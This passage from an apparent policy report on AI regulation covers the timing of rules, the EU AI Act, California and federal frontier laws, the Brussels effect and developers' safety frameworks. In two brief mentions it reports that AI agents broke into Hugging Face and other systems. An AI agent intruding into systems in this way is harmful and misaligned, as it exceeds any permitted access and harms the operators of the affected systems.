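Even someone who expects AI to do more harm than good, and would otherwise avoid it, might favor a limited trial, because the trial might show that AI is safe and so open the way to wider use. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs and buildings, but less well when people change their behavior in response to the product. For example, a laboratory test can measure whether a chatbot gives wrong answers, but not what happens to a school when every student has one.

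His argument changes the worked example. If harm lasts and an early rule also stops anyone from finding out whether the technology is dangerous, the government would still face a 10% risk after the first period. It would then drop the rule, because the expected harm of 2 is less than the cost of 3. Acting early would therefore cost 5 in total, compared with 4 for waiting.

Disclosure rules have the opposite effect. If companies can keep incidents secret, a government that waits may learn nothing. Even if harm stops as soon as a rule starts, waiting without information leads to a total loss of 4, or 2 in each of two periods, compared with 3.3 under a reporting rule that reveals the truth. Gans's objection is therefore a strong argument against a moratorium but a very weak one against a duty to report incidents.

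More recent work combines the two kinds of learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) studies a regulator that knows less than the company it regulates and does not know how the company learns. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), stresses that a regulator often cannot know in advance what an industry will discover or how soon. *Technology Speed Limits* proves that the regulator's safest policy is to cap how far a company may scale up the technology in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. The company can go slower than the cap if it learns something worrying. Unlike the other policies that offer the same protection, this one gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later.

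The guarantee is only that society does at least as well as it would have if the regulator had steered the technology with the same information, so a badly informed regulator could still set a poor cap. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 sets such a cap, since a company that crosses their computation thresholds takes on duties but may keep growing.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a two-step decision. The regulator first either allows immediate release or requires a limited trial, and after a trial it either allows the product or withdraws it. The compulsory clearance that the White House considered in May 2026 would have come close to this. The voluntary testing that the White House adopted instead can produce the same information but gives the government no power to act on it.

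### How the early rules have aged

The AI Act is the best evidence for the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. The April 2021 draft had no provisions on general-purpose AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*, some people were asking for such provisions by that August, and Slovenia, then chairing the Council, added an article on general-purpose AI soon afterward.

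The member states agreed their position on 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) called for some of the high-risk requirements to apply to general-purpose systems built into high-risk products, but left the details to a later measure. In June 2023, Parliament added duties for the developers of the underlying models. What Chun and colleagues call a parallel track for general-purpose AI remained in the final text after a dispute with France, Germany and Italy in November 2023.

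The Council had already been working on general-purpose AI for a year when ChatGPT came out, but lawmakers then saw that a modest extension of the high-risk rules would not be enough. Both sides of the timing debate can fairly cite this episode, because the early proposal missed the most important development in its field but also gave legislators a bill to amend.

A similar gap has since opened over AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include agents, but companies have to guess what the Act requires of them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. A few months later, agents broke into Hugging Face. The paper also concludes that a high-risk agent whose behavior changes in ways nobody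 can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

Computation thresholds become outdated more predictably. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. A model that takes 4 × 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^25, the EU's threshold, in two years. A year later, a company could train an equally capable and equally dangerous model with half that amount.

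The Act partly addresses this problem, because the number only creates a presumption. The underlying test, quoted in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), is whether a model's capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. This test keeps up with progress, but as the frontier advances, a model that once met the test may no longer do so, even though it remains just as able to help someone attack a hospital's computers.

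In the United States, states and federal agencies have regulated AI without waiting for Congress. According to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited by Reason, 38 states adopted AI measures in 2025, and federal agencies have continued to apply older laws. Collingridge might have liked this variety because one state can correct a mistake without affecting the others, but a state cannot protect its residents from a model stolen elsewhere.

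Colorado's first law and the AI Act's high-risk rules were early and broad, and legislators changed both before they took effect. The narrower duties on frontier developers in the EU and California began roughly as planned. This difference favors narrow rules, although industry pressure and a lack of standards also contributed to the changes. The changes also weaken the argument that early rules are permanent, as does President Biden's executive order, which lasted less than fifteen months.

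### Rules that can change

Several legal devices make an early rule easier to correct. One is the delegated act, in which the Commission changes a specific part of an EU law using a power that Parliament and the Council have given it. The Commission can change the AI Act's computation threshold this way. As signed in 2024, the Act grants this power for five years at a time and gives Parliament and the Council three months to object to a change, which they can extend to six. This is far quicker than passing a new law. But the Commission still has to use the power, and the threshold is the same 10^25 that negotiators settled on in 2023.

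Officials and experts can revise a code of practice without a vote, so a code suits testing methods that may be out of date within a year. But the companies being supervised know the subject better than most of the officials who negotiate the code with them.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, go further in *Regulatory Markets*. They propose that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each company would have to hire one, and the government would judge the regulators by their results. The verification organizations in the FRONTIER Act follow a similar idea. Private regulators could adapt faster than a legislature, but they would compete for the business of the companies they supervise, so the system would depend heavily on the government's willingness to withdraw licenses.

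Review dates are the mildest way to provide for a law's later revision, because they oblige officials to look at the evidence but leave the rule unchanged unless officials act. The 2024 text of the AI Act requires the Commission to reconsider the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, and to report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that.

A sunset clause reverses that default, because the rule expires unless legislators renew it. The June 2026 draft behind the FRONTIER Act applied one to both its duties and its limits on state law. In the worked example, a sunset removes the risk of keeping a useless rule but adds the risk of losing a useful one. If harm is lasting, acting early with a sunset is still better than waiting, as long as the chance that legislators fail to renew a needed rule is below about 41%. Even a rule that always expired would lead to a loss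 of 5, compared with 6 for a rule that nobody could repeal.

The chance that a law with a sunset clause will be renewed depends on the legislature. The veto points in Congress would make a federal AI statute hard to repeal, so a sunset clause appeals to anyone worried about a bad law. But they would also make the statute hard to renew, because a company that disliked it would need to block renewal at only one of them.

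## What the differences do to companies and to other countries

Rules on frontier models can affect people outside the jurisdiction that passed them, because developers sell the same models in many countries. In a 2012 article, Bradford called the spread of EU rules abroad the Brussels effect. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) distinguish two routes in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. Companies may follow EU rules worldwide because a separate version for Europe would cost more (the de facto effect), and other governments may adopt rules influenced by the EU's (the de jure effect).

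The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is the usual example of companies applying EU rules abroad and of other countries copying them. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 Princeton thesis by Jeremy Colvin, which found that only 58% of popular websites gave American users both the GDPR right to delete their data and the right to take it to another service. Six countries, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand, had adopted similar rules.

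### When one version costs less than two

A company facing a strict EU rule has to decide whether to stay in the European market. If it stays, it can sell the compliant version everywhere or keep another version for the rest of the world. In simplified form, selling one version everywhere is more profitable when

sales lost outside the EU + extra running costs outside the EU < cost of making and maintaining a second version.

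Suppose the EU version of a model would bring in $10 million less outside Europe, and cost $20 million more to run there, than a separate version. The company should sell the EU version everywhere if making the second version would cost more than $30 million. When compliance affects training, a second version could require another training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so selling a single version would be much more profitable. But if the company only has to add a notice to a chatbot, it can show the notice just to Europeans at almost no cost.

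Siegmann and Anderljung list five conditions that make a single version more likely. They wrote before ChatGPT appeared and focused mainly on high-risk systems, but the same conditions can be checked for frontier models.

The EU's market has to be large, and multinational companies have to dominate it. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU at 15% or more of the global AI market. Frontier models meet this condition better than many high-risk systems, because local companies often supply the systems used for credit scoring and government services. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed at least the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. They would have had little reason to sign if they planned to leave the EU market.

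EU rules can also change what companies do elsewhere only if they are stricter than other countries' rules on at least one point. They are stricter on copyright and on the range of harms a developer must assess. But Illinois requires an annual outside audit and California covers some internal use of models, so a company that wants one set of procedures cannot simply adopt the European ones. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the United States to stay less strict than the EU. Congress has, but not every state law has.

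The condition most in doubt is regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to enforce them. Without enforcement, companies can ignore a rule even inside the EU. A year after the EU began requiring companies to publish a summary of their training content, more than 30 had not done so. Enforcement can also draw political threats. When the EU announced a fine of €890 million on Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports.

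Demand must hold up when a rule raises costs or lowers quality. Securing a model's weights better hardly changes what customers see, so buyers outside Europe have no reason to prefer a less secure version. Copyright rules are more likely to affect demand, because a developer that leaves copyrighted material out of its training data may produce a weaker model.

Finally, making separate versions for different regions must be expensive. A developer cannot protect a model's weights only for its European customers, since a thief who copies them has the whole model. Dangerous capabilities also belong to the model, so tests done for EU regulators apply to it everywhere. Labels and product features are much easier to limit to one region, because blocking a feature by location is routine. Separating users by nationality is harder, and Anthropic could not do it at short notice in June 2026.

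These conditions therefore make it more likely that companies will apply the EU's rules on security and pre-release testing worldwide, even where no law requires it, but there is little reason to expect the same for its rules on labels or copyright.

### Why the AI Act may travel less well

In *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, Almada (2025) expects the Act to spread less than the GDPR did. The Act has 113 articles and 13 annexes, and it relies on standards bodies and national authorities with decades of experience in product safety. Another country could copy the text quickly but would need longer to build similar institutions. The Act's risk categories also reflect political bargains between Europeans, which lawmakers elsewhere have no reason to repeat. They can choose other models, such as the Council of Europe convention, which puts more weight on individual rights.

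Almada's objection is stronger for the high-risk rules than for the chapter on frontier models, which one office applies to a handful of companies. But a small country that copied the chapter would still need staff who can evaluate a frontier model and a market that developers would not want to lose. Copying a law also does not guarantee results. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, more than a dozen countries followed the EU's 1985 directive on product liability, although it had led to little litigation in the EU itself.

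Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher and former Hong Kong legislator, raises a different objection in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* He argues that the effect is passive because it depends on foreign companies wanting to sell in Europe. Many governments now want language models trained on their own languages, domestic AI companies and control over their data. They compete through subsidies and export controls, and the size of the European market has little influence on these policies. He therefore wants Europe to pursue a "Brussels Agenda", under which it would keep its commitment to rights, put more effort into global standards, and defend forms of governance that include companies, researchers and civil society alongside governments.

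This helps explain why a government might reject the EU's regulatory approach, but it is a weaker explanation of what a multinational developer will do. A company building a national AI model for its home market may never be subject to the AI Act, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell in Europe regardless of what other governments think about digital sovereignty.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, questions whether the EU leads at all. He draws on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance, in which several independent authorities face the same problem and none of them knows the best solution. Each tries its own approach while watching the others, copies what works, and may keep different rules where its circumstances differ. Crum thinks AI fits this description because its risks are so uncertain and because much of the AI Act sets out procedures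 without fixing results. He places the Brussels effect, in which the EU is widely recognized as the world's rule-setter, at the extreme of a spectrum and experimentalism at a more moderate point on it. Crum wrote too soon after the Act's adoption to test either idea.

Each account makes predictions that later events could contradict.

| Account | What should happen | What would count against it |
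|---|---|---|
| De facto effect | Developers apply EU-only duties outside Europe | They do only what other laws also require |
| De jure effect | Countries adopt EU-like duties after the EU does | Similar rules appear earlier or come from elsewhere |
| EU-specific institutions | Countries borrow risk categories but not the machinery | Countries copy and enforce the whole system |
| Digital sovereignty | Governments write rules to suit their own AI industry | They adopt EU rules that burden it |
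| Mutual learning | The EU also changes its rules after seeing results elsewhere | Borrowing runs only outward from the EU |

Duties that only the EU imposes show most clearly how EU law changes what companies do. If a developer publishes a safety framework that both the EU and California require, nobody can tell which law led it to do so.

### What developers have done

Several developers use the same document in the United States and the EU. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as both the safety framework that California requires and the public summary for the EU Code. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". xAI released a framework the same month and stated that it complied with California's law (xAI, 2025). The June 2026 version uses terms from the Code's safety chapter (xAI, 2026).

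OpenAI's document combines the two sets of rules. It defines a risk as severe if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the same figures California uses to define catastrophic risk. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which is on the European list but outside California's definition.

Manipulation, the subject added because of the EU, is the least developed part of OpenAI's document. OpenAI sets out three levels of capability each for hacking, chemical and biological threats, and loss of control, with examples of what a model at each level can do. It sets no such levels for manipulation, calls its approach there "exploratory" and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. The EU has thus added a subject to a document that OpenAI uses worldwide, but has not yet led the company to test for manipulation as it does for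 the other subjects.

The rest of the document is weak evidence for a Brussels effect, because safety frameworks are older than both laws. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, dates the first frameworks to September 2023. By December 2025, 20 companies had promised to publish one and 12 had done so, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento may both have copied the industry. Anthropic supports the law on the grounds that it stops companies from quietly abandoning such practices when competition intensifies.

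Anthropic and OpenAI have each kept an older, voluntary safety policy alongside the new compliance document. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), reports that Google DeepMind has not split its policy this way and calls such a split unnecessary. The split poses a risk to the public because a company that could be penalized for breaking its published plan has a reason to keep its more ambitious promises in the document that no law covers.

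Meta cited legal uncertainties when it refused to sign the Code, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* (2025). Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that companies that don't sign lose the legal certainty the Code offers. Anthropic, which signed, argued that flexible safety standards would help AI spread in Europe. Despite refusing to sign, Meta has a safety framework and is among the 12 companies on METR's list.

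xAI's decision to sign only the safety chapter matches the economics of separate versions quite well. That chapter's duties are the hardest to confine to Europe, while on copyright the EU asks for more than the American frontier laws do.

Companies have also delayed or withheld products in the EU. Google launched its chatbot Bard there in July 2023, about four months later than in the United States and Britain, after the Irish data protection authority raised questions. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would delay Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, and released them there the next spring. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming Llama models that process images as well as text from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment.

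All these decisions came before the AI Act's duties for model providers began to apply, so they are evidence about European digital law in general. Companies also have an interest in blaming regulation for a delay, since European customers may then complain to their governments. Europeans lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 because of an American order.

### What states and other countries have copied

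American states have so far borrowed more visibly from one another than from the EU. New York rewrote its RAISE Act to resemble California's law, and Illinois combined disclosure duties with an audit. Siegmann and Anderljung anticipated a "California effect", in which the state's AI rules influence federal ones. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations is consistent with this, although President Biden's 2023 order had already used it.

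Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways for EU rules to enter other countries' laws:

- A government copies them because it trusts the EU's work.
- The EU promotes them in negotiations and international bodies.
- Companies that already comply lobby for similar rules elsewhere, so that local competitors face the same costs.
- Trade or legal conditions reward countries that adopt them.

Company lobbying had helped spread only one earlier EU scheme abroad, on environmental management. In 2025, OpenAI asked California to accept a signature on the EU Code as compliance with the state's own rules. This came close to lobbying for EU rules abroad, but it would have spared OpenAI a second set of duties without putting any on its competitors.

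There is limited evidence that other countries copied the EU directly. Almada considers South Korea's law and Brazil's bill close to the EU's approach, because both sort AI uses by risk and rely on established methods of risk regulation. But he notes that Brazil was discussing an AI bill in February 2020, more than a year before the Commission's proposal. Sorting products by risk is a common regulatory method, so a shared structure does not show that either country copied the EU. Amendments that follow a change in the EU's own text, such as the Digital Omnibus, would be better evidence.

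The EU AI Act can also apply to companies in countries that have copied none of its rules, if someone uses their systems' output inside the EU. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) applies the same business scenarios to South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. If a Nigerian firm calculates credit scores for a European bank, its system may count as high-risk under the Act. The Act probably does not apply to an African bank that buys a European system and uses the results only at home, although the bank's supplier may still pass on documentation and restrictions.

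Contracts can impose duties on companies that the law does not. A Kenyan company that labels data for a European developer does not become a provider of AI under the Act, but its customer may demand records, audit rights and help with investigations. Okoro and Radeljić warn that these demands may come from the customer's own policies or its duties under banking rules, so suppliers should not assume that the Act requires everything a customer asks for. A company may also be unable to comply because another firm holds the test results or training records it needs.

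The study analyzes laws and documents, so it shows how these demands could arise but does not count how many African companies have received them. It gives August 2026 as the start date for the main high-risk duties, although the Digital Omnibus had already postponed them. A supplier of credit scores now has until December 2027 to comply, though its customers may ask it to do so sooner. All four countries have data protection laws and an AI strategy or policy framework, but the study does not examine whether any of them borrowed from the AI Act.

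The broad part of the AI Act matters more to these countries than the chapter on frontier models, because they have many companies that use or supply AI but no leading frontier developer. So the EU's delay gave more time to their companies as well as to European ones.

### Duplicated work, avoidance and gaps

Faveri and colleagues describe a dilemma for any government that writes AI rules after others have. If it copies existing rules, companies have less to learn, but any mistakes in those rules become harder to remove. If it writes different rules, it may improve on the existing ones but adds to the confusion.

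Differences in incident reporting rules add to companies' costs. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research center CSIS, finds that state and European frontier rules share common elements but set different deadlines. If a developer discovers on a Monday that someone has stolen a model's weights, it may have to report the theft to New York by Thursday, while California allows 15 days unless lives are in immediate danger. The EU Code sets its own deadlines. A large developer can investigate once and work to the shortest deadline, so the extra cost is small compared with the cost of training. A small supplier that answers a different questionnaire from every customer has a harder time because it must spread the cost over far fewer sales.

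The differences also give companies a reason to look for the most convenient regulator. Moving its headquarters helps a frontier developer little, because the EU's duties depend on where it sells a model. Companies can avoid rules more easily with models they haven't released. The AI Act excludes research and development, which may leave the Commission unable to oversee months of internal testing. A company can also delay its launch in a strict market until it has tried the product on customers elsewhere.

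Separate reporting rules can also make it harder to track an incident that crosses borders. A California agency and the AI Office might each receive a report about an attack like the one on Hugging Face, written to different definitions. Unless they have agreed to share information, neither may realize that both reports concern the same agents, and a third country whose systems the agents also entered may receive no report at all. Stricter rules in either place would not solve this without an agreement to exchange reports.

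Different rules allow governments to compare results, which is the benefit Crum's theory emphasizes. Results from Illinois could show whether annual audits find problems that published safety plans miss. But there are only a few frontier developers, and most fall under several of these laws at once. The more widely they apply one jurisdiction's rules, the harder it is to measure what those rules achieve. If a developer hires an auditor for Illinois and then corrects its procedures everywhere, Californians gain the same protection and a comparison of the two states will show no difference.

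Governments can still learn from the results of each method. Regulators could check an auditor's findings against the company's published plan, its incident reports and its answers to the AI Office. To do this, they would need access to one another's evidence, much of which is confidential.

### What recognition and common standards would solve

Under mutual recognition, two governments keep their own rules but accept some of each other's checks. An audit of a developer's security done for Illinois could then count in Brussels, so the developer would not have to pay for a second one. A common technical standard instead gives everyone the same definitions or test methods. Faveri and colleagues call deliberate overlap between rules "regulatory interoperability", which can include several countries writing the same standard into their laws.

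Mutual recognition works only if each side has checks that the other can accept. California requires no outside audit, and federal testing in the United States is voluntary, so the EU would often have only a company's own account to accept. Duties that exist on only one side would also still apply. A developer that fully complied with California's rules, for example, would still have to publish a summary of its training content in the EU. And if one country licensed careless auditors, companies would hire them and use the results everywhere, so each government would need the right to reject checks it does not trust.

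Common standards would make test results and incident reports easier to compare, and would help countries that cannot afford to design their own tests. Almada expects companies to use technical standards outside the country that adopted them, but he thinks competition from international and American standards will limit the EU's influence. OpenAI's framework fits his expectation, since it cites ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

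Standards bodies are slow, however, as the missed deadlines for the AI Act's high-risk rules demonstrated. Even with a standard, governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept. If a standard test showed that a model could complete four out of ten simulated attacks on a power company, regulators in Brussels and Washington could agree on that result and still disagree about whether the developer should release the model.
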